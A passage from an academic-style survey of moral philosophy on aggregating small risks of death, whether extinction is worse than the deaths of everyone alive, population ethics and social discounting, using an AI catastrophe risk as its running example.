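In the running example, the people who face the danger also receive the benefit. Often they are different people, and theories that restrict aggregation then give small risks even less weight. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives. He could instead fund AI security research. Each of the 100 million people in a country has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in the same AI catastrophe, and Arthur's money would halve that chance. Expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save five times as many lives on average as the treatment.

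Curran considers ex ante and ex post versions of two views, one that forbids aggregation altogether and one that allows it among relevant claims. She argues that all four versions imply that Arthur should treat the patients.

If we judge the choice ex ante and reject all aggregation, we may compare only one person with one other, so we should help the patients. Each patient can escape almost certain death, while each citizen can reduce their risk of death by only one in two million.

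Under limited aggregation, the citizens could still win if their claims were relevant. Curran argues that they are not, using Voorhoeve's test, which asks whether someone may put their own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. Nobody else can help, and if he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. Curran concludes that if Harry may not put avoiding this tiny risk ahead of saving the child's life, then a tiny risk of death is as irrelevant to a nearly certain death as a headache is.

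The ex post theories look more promising for the citizens, because 50 expected deaths sound like 50 strong complaints. Curran agrees that there would be 50 strong complaints if the risks were independent. But the citizens will live or die together, so the research cannot save just 50 of them. It has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people, and otherwise it will save nobody. We therefore have to discount each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%. A theorist who compares these complaints one at a time with a patient's complaint will choose the patients.

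This leaves limited aggregation judged ex post. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the ten patients that helping them would have meant letting about 50 other people die. He cannot say this when the risk is shared, because he is almost sure that nobody would have died if he had helped them. Curran thinks that adding up complaints about such remote risks would fail to respect what the patients stand to lose. These complaints also fail Voorhoeve's test, since nobody may leave a stranger to die to reduce their own risk of death by one in two million.

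One objection is that catastrophic risks may be much larger than one in a million, as many estimates for AI are. Curran replies that the citizens' complaints are weak because Arthur can reduce the risk only slightly. If the risk were high, the citizens might have somewhat more priority for being badly off, but Arthur's reduction would still be slight. This reply also means that her argument applies more clearly to one donor's contribution than to decisions that change the risk substantially. A government measure that reduced everyone's risk by a full percentage point would be worth about five months of life to each person, and it is not obvious that Harry would have to cross the road if he had a 1% chance of dying on the way.

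In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) reaches a similar verdict using real charities. In the example, Sarah can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, which would transfer cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The research has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible theories that restrict aggregation favor the households, even if the research does more good in expectation.

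Heikkinen adapts an argument from Frick for judging choices ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose a million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. One fails at random in 1% of children. The other always prevents the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a known gene. Either choice leads to 10,000 deaths, so the two look alike ex post, when judged by their outcomes. Yet it seems much worse to choose the vaccine that is certain from the start to kill particular children.

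But if certain deaths always took priority over risks, we would have to save one known person rather than any number of people we could not yet name. To avoid this, Frick holds that morality includes both individual claims and the total amount of good. Heikkinen accepts this, and therefore assumes that the research does more good than the cash, but not overwhelmingly more. Lazar objects that if the total good can override individual claims, enough headaches can outweigh a death after all. Heikkinen advises people who want to prioritize the far future to argue against restrictions on aggregation, because they are unlikely to find many projects that satisfy those restrictions.

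The theories have a similar difficulty with ordinary disaster planning. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a city of 10 million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project could remove the danger, but the same money could save one dying patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 people on average. But because the residents would all die together, a theorist who forbids aggregation must save Donald, whether judging ex ante or ex post.

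Curran agrees that this is hard to accept. She proposes judging a whole program of disaster prevention instead of one volcano. Eruptions, floods and earthquakes happen regularly somewhere, so we can expect a large enough program to save lives, which gives its supporters strong ex post complaints. This works less well for extinction, which can happen only once, so even a long program of prevention may have only a modest chance of making a difference. Curran suspects that no theory can both protect one person from being outweighed by a crowd's minor inconveniences and let us attend to catastrophic risks.

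### Counting small risks of death

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tries to find a theory that does both. In his main example, you can either remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all be killed or save 100 Texans from certain death. Helping the New Yorkers would save 800 lives on average, and Francis thinks a limited aggregationist should help them.

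His argument begins with a different choice. A lottery will pick 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers at random to die, and you can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted, who is otherwise certain to die. Almost everyone would save the 800. So each New Yorker's 1-in-10,000 risk must be relevant to Ted's certain death.

Francis then adds a principle, drawn from the separateness of persons, that the relevance and strength of someone's claim cannot depend on how many other people we could help at the same time. So a New Yorker's risk would be just as relevant if nobody else were in the lottery, and it must stay relevant if all 8 million would die together. Once their claims count, the New Yorkers outweigh the Texans by 800 expected deaths to 100. The same reasoning would lead Arthur to fund the research.

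Curran can also save the 800 by judging ex post, because their deaths are certain. But she must then hold that a New Yorker's complaint is strong when the risks are independent and weak when they are shared, which violates Francis's principle. Her case of the choking child helps less to decide between them than it first appears, because Harry should cross the road whether his small risk is irrelevant or it counts but is outweighed by the child's much greater danger.

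Something must still prevent small risks from having too much power. If a tiny risk of death could make a headache irrelevant, nobody could drive to a pharmacy, because every trip slightly endangers pedestrians. Francis therefore measures a claim differently for different purposes:

- Whether a claim is strong enough to stay relevant depends on the worst harm the person might suffer.
- Whether it can make other claims irrelevant depends on the person's expected loss.
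- How much it adds to the total also depends on the expected loss.

A 1-in-10,000 risk of death can therefore count against a certain death, but cannot prevent headaches from counting against it.

This has an implication that many opponents of aggregation will dislike. Suppose a randomly chosen Californian will die unless everyone in Texas suffers a migraine. Each Californian's expected loss is small, so the migraines count, and if there are enough of them, we should prevent them and let the Californian die. Horton thinks it bizarre to protect a named person from death at the cost of any number of migraines, but let someone die because the random choice has not yet been made.

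Francis answers with the example of aircraft entertainment systems. Making them accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, their production causes between 100 and 330 of the roughly 3.3 million deaths a year that one study attributed to air pollution. Few people think we must therefore stop making them. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, a ban would seem much more reasonable. The exact numbers are doubtful, as he says, but the example suggests that people's intuitions differ depending on whether anyone can identify the victims.

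Lazar tries to solve the problem by combining the two ways of judging. He proposes that only a person's prospects can give them a claim, but that enough expected deaths on the other side can defeat it. Suppose Xavier has an even chance of dying, while each of 10 million other people has a one-in-a-million chance. Xavier has a claim, because nobody has to accept an even chance of death to prevent ten expected deaths. But ten expected deaths outweigh half an expected death, so we should help the others. If Xavier instead faces a 90% chance of death and the others face only headaches, no number of headaches can defeat his claim. To get these results, Lazar has to use a group's combined interests to decide whether one person has a claim at all. Francis thinks that comparing a person with a group in this way gives up the best reason for restricting aggregation.

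Francis's theory supports the policy in both versions of the running example, because everyone's prospects improve and nobody has a claim against the policy. The theory would support it even if half the world received the extra week and the other half bore the risk. The 4 billion weeks gained would total 77 million years, against 16 million expected years lost, and one person's expected loss of 1.5 days is too small to make another's gain of seven days irrelevant. Limited aggregation of this kind protects people who individually face a large danger, but it gives the same answer as adding everything up when each person's share of the danger is small.

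### A corridor of buttons

Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses repeated risks to challenge limited aggregation directly. Wu reconstructs the argument with three cases, using "a zillion" to mean any large enough number.

In the simplest case, you can cure someone's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that another person will die. It seems you should snap. In a second case, a single snap would cure a zillion headaches and kill one random person out of a zillion others. A limited aggregationist says you must not snap. In a third case, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives someone else one of the zillion tickets in a lottery whose winner will die. Pressing any one button seems no different from snapping your fingers to cure one headache. But if you press them all, you cure a zillion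 headaches and kill one random person, which the limited aggregationist says you must not do.

Francis can escape by allowing the single snap that cures a zillion headaches, since no particular person is likely to die. Wu shows that the same trouble arises without any risk. Suppose a limited aggregationist would save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but would save a life rather than any number of fingers. Over three days they must choose between different groups of islanders:

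| Day | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |

Each day they save the group on the right. By Wednesday night they have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If they had chosen the groups on the left, they would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu thinks the conflict comes from mixing two ways of making decisions over time. Someone can judge each choice by its own effects, including its effects on later options, or compare complete plans and follow the best one. Each of the three choices is correct when judged separately, but together they form a plan that is clearly worse than the alternative. Horton's argument requires both methods to be right at once, and Wu sees no reason to think they are.

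Other familiar beliefs lead to the same conflict. In one thought experiment, a machine gives you electric shocks and has a thousand settings, each barely more painful than the last. You receive $10,000 for each step up. Every step seems worth taking, but $10 million doesn't seem worth constant agony. If this conflict is a puzzle for everyone, it is not a special reason to reject limited aggregation.

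Horton objects to both methods. If you judge each choice separately, you must save the groups on the right one day at a time. But if you could settle all three choices at once on Monday, you would have to save the groups on the left. If you follow a plan, whom you should save on Monday may depend on whether your weak heart will last until Wednesday, which seems to have nothing to do with Monday's islanders. Wu replies that each objection persuades only people who already favor the other method, so a limited aggregationist should choose one and accept its odd results. This is a fair defense against the charge of contradiction, but it leaves governments without an answer to Lazar's problem, because Wu does not say which method applies when an official approves one small risk after another.

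The choice of method matters less when the same people receive every benefit and share every risk. Suppose a government adopts the shared version of the running example a thousand times. Anyone who survives gains about 19 years. The chance that everyone dies along the way is about 9.5%, an expected loss of less than four of each person's original 40 years. The gains and losses grow together, so each policy passes when judged alone, and so does the whole series, even if complaints are discounted ex post. Under any of these methods, a living person would have no grounds to object to the series, despite its nearly one-in-ten chance of ending humanity.

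## Is extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive?

Calculations about living people leave out the later generations whom extinction would prevent from existing. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Nearly everyone ranks these outcomes in the same order, but Parfit asked which is greater, the difference between peace and the first war or the difference between the two wars. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. If we count only deaths, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. Parfit thought the second was much larger. His reason, as Alexandrie and Eden (2023) recount in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, was that Earth will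 stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and almost all of human history might still lie ahead. If that whole history lasted a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be "only a fraction of a second".

The total view is the simplest support for this argument. It holds that a good life adds to the sum of well-being no matter when someone lives it, so an outcome without that life is worse, even if nobody is left to miss it.

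### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how large the sum could become. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives, which agrees with his figure of more than ten trillion. Including people simulated on computers raises the total to 10³⁸ lives per century. He gave this as about 10²⁹ lives per second, although dividing 10³⁸ by the number of seconds in a century gives roughly a third of that.

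Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. In his calculation, a settled supercluster lasts *T* years and produces the same well-being each year.

- A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of the total.
- Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 1% of the total, in expectation.
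- The two are equal when *D* = *T*/100.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, as Bostrom said. Reducing it by 0.01 percentage points would justify delaying advanced AI by 100,000 years, far longer than anyone proposes. If humanity has only an even chance of surviving, the acceptable delays double, because waiting loses nothing in the futures where everyone is already dead.

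The result holds even if people never settle space. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, describes a smaller estimate that Bostrom gave in 2013, in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future people. In the running example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹² lives, compared with 800,000 expected deaths among the living. The extra week for everyone adds up to only about 1.5 million century-long lives. The policy would therefore be worthwhile only if the added risk were below about 1 in 6.5 billion, compared with 1 in 2,090 when we counted only the living.

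Totals this large can also justify terrible things. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive. A government that maximized the total could let nearly everyone die to achieve that reduction, provided enough people survived to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments cannot base their policies on reasoning that would require such sacrifices from the present generation. They think the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't need that reasoning, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more.

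The total view also has a difficulty unrelated to risk. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, describes a world of ten billion people with excellent lives. If we add up well-being, a world with vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than that one. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking outcomes by average well-being avoids it, but may not change how we judge extinction. Alexandrie and Eden cite a result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that average views have much the same practical implications as additive ones when there are enough other lives we cannot affect, such as those already lived.

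### Making people happy or making happy people

These calculations fail if a life that never begins is not a loss. Jan Narveson's well-known slogan for this idea is that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports his conclusion that nothing bad would have happened if humanity died out because everyone freely chose to have no children.

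On this person-affecting view, only the 800,000 expected deaths in the running example count, not the 10¹² expected lives, so the week is worth the risk. Extinction is no longer much worse than Parfit's first war, but it is still a disaster. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that billions of premature deaths are enough to make even fairly small reductions in extinction risk worthwhile.

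Neutrality about adding people is hard to define. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with a better life. If each way of having the child is exactly as good as having no child, then the two lives must be equally good, which is false. John Broome argued that neutrality must therefore be looser, so that adding a person makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. He called this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel real harms. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is bad, and prevent countless births, which is neutral in the loose sense. Together, these effects might not be worse than survival, a result that almost no defender of neutrality wants.

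Most people are not neutral about every new life. They think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer constantly, but they see no duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the *asymmetry*. Taken literally, it makes the future look worse than neutral. If one in a million of those 10¹⁶ future people had miserable lives, there would be 10 billion miserable lives, and the happy lives would add no value to offset them. Preventing the future would then be an improvement. The philosopher David Benatar does think it would be better if humanity ended, though only by people choosing not to have children. Torres notes that almost nobody who welcomes an empty world would accept killing people to bring it about.

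Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives offset miserable ones without making the total positive. A mostly happy future is then neutral. But if a happy life can make up for someone else's misery, it is hard to explain why it counts for nothing once there is no misery left to offset.

### Who counts as affected?

On a strict person-affecting view, only people who already exist count. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case that is a problem for this view. A lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills or injures thousands of people, all of whom would have been born whether or not he had checked it. None of them existed when he skipped the check, so the strict view implies that he didn't need to consider their interests.

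Counting whoever *will* exist solves this problem, but only because the technician's choice did not affect who was born. Large policies do affect who is born, which leads to the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a country chooses a cheap source of energy that will cause a disaster in a few centuries. The choice changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. Eventually, no one alive would have existed without the policy. If the disaster's victims have lives worth living, the policy was therefore not worse for them.

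Parfit thought such a policy could clearly be wrong. He defended what he called the No-Difference View, which holds that greatly lowering the quality of future lives is equally bad whether or not it is worse for anyone in particular. He hoped everyone would accept this view, but later acknowledged that not everyone had.

Someone can accept the No-Difference View and still deny that extinction deprives anyone of a future. They can care how well later people live, whoever those people are, without caring whether there are any. On this wider person-affecting view, it is wrong to leave our successors a poisoned planet, but there is no objection to having no successors. Bostrom notes that if we insist on comparing the same individuals, the wider view gives nearly the same answers as the strict one. Almost any choice with large effects on the future changes who will be born, so future people are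 left out of the comparison.

The views differ in what they say about delaying a technology that would save or improve lives:

| Who counts | What extinction costs | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Their remaining years | The benefits they miss, above all if they die waiting |
| Whoever will exist | The same, since nobody comes later | The same, plus benefits missed by people born during the delay |
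| Everyone who could exist (total view) | The same, plus all later good lives | A small part of a very long future |

Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, assuming ordinary lifespans. He thought a person-affecting utilitarian should regard this loss as very important, but comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. He added that advanced technology might let some living people survive almost indefinitely. If so, they have much more to lose from extinction, but also from dying of old age before the technology arrives. A total utilitarian should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance these two dangers. Bostrom built a numerical model of that balance in 2026.

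### Reasons that need no total

Many people who reject the total view still think the end of humanity would be a special kind of loss. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick defends neutrality about creating people but argues that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is worth valuing for its own sake. Someone who cares about the survival of tigers, for example, wants there to be tigers in a thousand years, but need not want as many tigers as possible. If humanity matters in the same way, we have a reason to prevent extinction that does not grow with the number of people who might live.

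This explains why Parfit's second war seems so much worse than the first without making future people outweigh everything else, but it doesn't establish how much worse. In the running example, the living gain about 121 million years of life on balance. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing humanity would cancel that gain only if humanity's survival were worth at least 1.2 trillion years of life, almost four times what everyone alive has left. Some people would find that figure too high and others absurdly low, and the idea of final value gives no way to decide between them.

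Samuel Scheffler argues from what living people care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Many would see little point in searching for a cure for cancer, reforming institutions or writing books, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Much of what we do seems worth doing because others will benefit from it or carry it on. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, so anyone who values music, friendship or jokes has a reason to want humanity to survive.

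The first part of this argument applies best to an extinction that people foresee. In the running example everyone dies at once, so nobody is left whose projects have lost their point. A publicly known risk might still have a milder effect of the same kind. The wish for valuable things to last applies however suddenly the end comes.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is more skeptical. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she applies Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist cannot reject anything, and the loss of civilization is not by itself a harm to any person, so causing extinction can be wrong only because of the pain, early death and distress it imposes on people who do exist. A catastrophe would be wrong for the same reasons as any other mass killing, but an extinction that imposed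 none of these harms would not be wrong. So a contractualist who judges policies ex ante has no special ground for rejecting the running example, since it improves every living person's prospects.

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and applies the distinction to extinction caused by superintelligence. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, such as Finneron-Burns's, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. *Further-loss views*, which include the total view and Frick's, also count the loss of what would have followed. Suppose a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity died out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, but the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest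 of conceivable crimes". Both would be appalled if the superintelligence killed everyone with drones or engineered diseases.

Torres, who doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone, largely accepts an equivalence view but argues that even on that view, extinction can be worse than its death toll suggests. People in other disasters can take comfort that others will survive. The last generation could not, and knowing that everyone was dying might cause a despair that no smaller catastrophe would.

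People who want to prevent human extinction may also disagree about what it is. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count nonbiological descendants as human if they have comparable moral status. On such definitions, a superintelligence that replaced us might be a continuation of humanity. A total utilitarian could then regard the killing of 8 billion people as a terrible crime that left most of the future's value intact, provided the machines had good lives. Frick's argument might also support the machines' survival, but only if they could inherit whatever has final value. The machines' well-being would not console someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive.

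### How long would humanity last?

The estimate of 10¹⁶ future people assumes that humanity will survive for a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how quickly the number falls if the danger returns every century. Let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will complete:

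(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + ... = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, which is close to some prominent estimates, the sum is only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is 999 centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century.

Removing all of this century's risk of extinction, but none of the risk in later centuries, would gain us exactly one century in expectation, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. Halving a 20% risk is worth no more than halving a 2% risk, because if humanity survives one very dangerous century, it will probably go extinct in one of the next few. A pessimist about extinction therefore has less reason than an optimist to think that preventing it has astronomical value.

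Bostrom's acceptable delay of 10 million years also shrinks. It was 1% of the time humanity could expect to last. At a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, that time is about 500 years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about five years, which is within the range people discuss for AI.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore large estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk, such as assuming that future centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, the value of each century might grow with the cube of time. This growth would add less value if the risk of extinction were high. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 60 centuries like the present one if the risk were 20%, and 75 million if it were 0.2%. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human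 extinction be?* compares 20 scenarios for how value and risk change over time, and finds that the value of reducing risk is finite in all of them.

A more promising reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord have argued that we are living through a *time of perils*, in which our technology has outgrown our ability to manage it, and that the danger will fall sharply if we survive this period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the perilous period lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity will almost certainly not survive the period anyway. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that danger only this weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but someone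 who faces it every day for a year would do better to enjoy the time that is left.

He finds the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils unconvincing. Humanity may grow wiser, but probably not thousands of times more careful. Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. He leaves aside the suggestion that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Many people in AI safety hope for this, and it would make the next few decades matter enormously. It would also make waiting more dangerous, because the other risks would continue until such a system arrived. At 0.1% per century, a thousand years of waiting would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage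 point.

Nobody knows whether the risk will fall, but even a small chance that it will can make the expected number of future people very large. If there is a 1% chance that humanity will become safe enough to produce 10¹⁶ more people, the expected number is at least 10¹⁴, however short the future would otherwise be. Thorstad's model shows that we can't expect an astronomical future if the risk stays constant and high. But we would have to be almost certain that it will stay high to conclude that the expected future is small.

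### How many people would there be?

Long-run population estimates are usually based on how many people Earth could support, while demographers base theirs on how many children people are likely to have. Thorstad reports that the average number of births per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and that demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion. *Depopulation and longtermism*, which introduces a chapter by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, says no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves. If births settle at 1.66 per woman, Geruso and Spears project only 20 to 30 billion more births, even without a catastrophe.

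Groups with high birth rates might reverse the decline, though their birth rates are falling too. Nobody can confidently project family sizes over thousands of years, and if machines can have good lives, human birth rates may be a poor guide to how many good lives there will be.

The running example shows how much these disagreements matter. For each estimate of the number of future people, the table gives the highest risk at which a week for everyone would still be worthwhile, assuming that each future life lasts a century and counts as much as a present one:

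| Future assumed | Expected future lives | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only the living count | 0 | 1 in 2,090 |
| 1 billion people, 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 1 in 4,700 |
| Declining population, no other catastrophe | 30 billion | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 billion people, 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 1 in 28,000 |
| 10 billion people, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 in 650,000 |
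| 1 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 6.5 billion |

The policy's risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes too high once we expect more than about 12 billion future lives. That is one and a half times the number of people alive today, and less than the 20 billion at the bottom of Geruso and Spears's range. A high risk of extinction from other causes could bring their projection below 12 billion, as could giving less weight to later lives. But if we count future people equally, a few more centuries at roughly today's population are enough to reject the policy, even if humanity never lasts billions of years or reaches other galaxies.

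### Would the survivors recover?

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the survivors of the first war would rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden test this assumption while granting that all good lives count equally. They divide the share of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent by the share of present lives it would end. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. For a smaller catastrophe, the ratio is close to zero if the population fully recovers and the future is long, but it is 1 if the population never recovers.

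Whether the population recovers after a disaster depends on why people have children. In the model named after the economist Thomas Malthus, land and other natural resources limit the population. Each survivor has more of these resources, can support more children, and has them until the population returns to its old size. If social norms determine family size instead, a world that loses half its people stays half as large as it would have been. In Robert Barro and Gary Becker's model, a shortage of workers raises wages. Higher income encourages parents to have more children, but they also lose more pay when they take time off work to raise them. With standard assumptions, Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect is larger after a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people, so the long-run loss is proportionally even larger than the initial one.

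They put more weight on a result that holds whether norms or wages decide how many children people have. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and people's reasons for having children do not change, so the population stays at half of what it would have been without the war.

This can reverse Parfit's answer even on the total view. If a population reduced to 1% never recovered, the first war would prevent 99% of all future lives, and killing the remaining 80 million people would prevent only the last 1%. The difference between peace and the first war would then be greater, as most people think it is.

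However, it is a strong assumption that such an effect would last as long as humanity does. The Malthusian model describes modern families badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen, but 80 million survivors among ruined cities might not behave like modern families. Over thousands of years, norms may change, or people who want many children may have more descendants. Alexandrie and Eden's calculation shows how much depends on permanence. They imagine saving a life with antimalarial bed nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital so that wages stay the same. If the larger population lasts forever and humanity can expect 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 creates 275 billion of them. They warn against taking the figure literally, and almost any permanent change would look enormous when multiplied by a future of that size.

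Whether humanity recovers from disasters also affects how we should read forecasts about AI, many of which concern disasters that most people would survive. If humanity always recovers, a disaster that kills a tenth of the population matters mainly to the people living through it. If it does not, the disaster also prevents a tenth of all future lives, and on the total view it is about a tenth as bad as extinction.

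## Should benefits and losses in the future count for less?

Estimates of the harm from extinction usually count a life in the distant future as much as a life today. But when governments compare costs and benefits, they *discount* later ones, usually reducing their weight by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a benefit a century away has about a twentieth of its full weight, and the deaths of 8 billion people in a thousand years would count for about a thousandth of one death today. The conclusion in the running example can therefore depend on a discount rate that officials chose for projects such as roads and hospitals.

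### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually begin with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the annual discount rate, the percentage by which an extra pound of spending loses value with each year of delay. It depends on three quantities:

- *g* is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.
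- *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much good from an extra pound. If *η* is 2, they get a quarter as much.
- *δ* is the rate of *pure time preference*, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. If *η* is 1, an extra pound will then do half as much good, so its value falls by 2% a year even if *δ* is zero.

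Another reason to discount is that later people may not exist. If there is a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance that anyone will exist to enjoy a benefit falls by 0.1% a year, which has the same effect as adding 0.1% to the discount rate. Some economists include this allowance in *δ*, which makes *δ* look like a preference for the present when part of it only reflects the probability of extinction. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance from February, gave it a separate term, adding 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for rising wealth to reach 3.5%.

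Rising wealth is a good reason to discount money, but not years of life. A pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, while an extra year may be just as good for both. The Treasury therefore left out the 2% for growth when it discounted effects on health and life, and used a rate of 1.5%. The growth term doesn't apply to the running example either, since it compares weeks of life with years of life. The remaining reasons to discount are the chance that later people will not exist and pure time preference. Of these, only pure time preference treats later people's well-being as less important.

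### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting future benefits "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey was less strict outside economics, saying in a 1925 talk that the eventual cooling of the world did not trouble him because its present value at compound discount was almost nothing.

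The fullest attack is *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), by Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen. They ask you to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a pure rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh more than 700 million deaths today. Even at the Treasury's 0.5%, it would outweigh about 28,000. Hardly anyone believes that people in the ancient world mattered so much more than we do, but anyone who applies the rate to our descendants must accept that Cleopatra could have applied it to us.

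Cowen and Parfit also compare time with distance. Effects far away are often harder to predict, and we may owe more to our neighbors than to strangers, but no one proposes that a person's suffering should count for 1% less with each mile. We would account for the uncertainty and the obligations directly. They think we should do the same with time, because none of the sensible reasons for caring less about later effects grows at a steady percentage rate forever. If our descendants will be richer, we can give extra money less weight. If a prediction may be wrong, we can multiply the predicted effect by its probability. A single rate for all these reasons will be wrong when they support different rates, for example when later people will be poorer than we are.

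### The case for it

Some economists justify discounting future benefits and losses by pointing to how people behave. People demand interest before they will lend, and governments and companies could earn a return by investing the money they spend on the future. A policy that yields less than an ordinary investment would then leave our descendants worse off than if we had invested the money and passed on the proceeds. This is a strong argument for discounting money, provided that someone actually invests it and passes it on. It doesn't show that well-being matters less when it comes later, and no fund could compensate people who never exist because everyone has died. People's impatience about their own lives is also weak evidence that they are justified in giving less weight to other people's futures.

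A more serious worry is that impartiality would require too much of the living. If investments grow and there will always be more people to enjoy the proceeds, almost any sacrifice now can do more good later. In a 2007 comment on climate economics, Partha Dasgupta illustrated this with a simple model where all income comes from capital. In the model, the best share of income to save is (*i* − *δ*)/(*ηi*), where *i* is the return on investment. With a return of 4%, *η* at 1 and *δ* at 0.1%, people should save 97.5% of their income. Kenneth Arrow thought that no generation could be morally required to sacrifice so much, and accepted some pure time preference for that reason.

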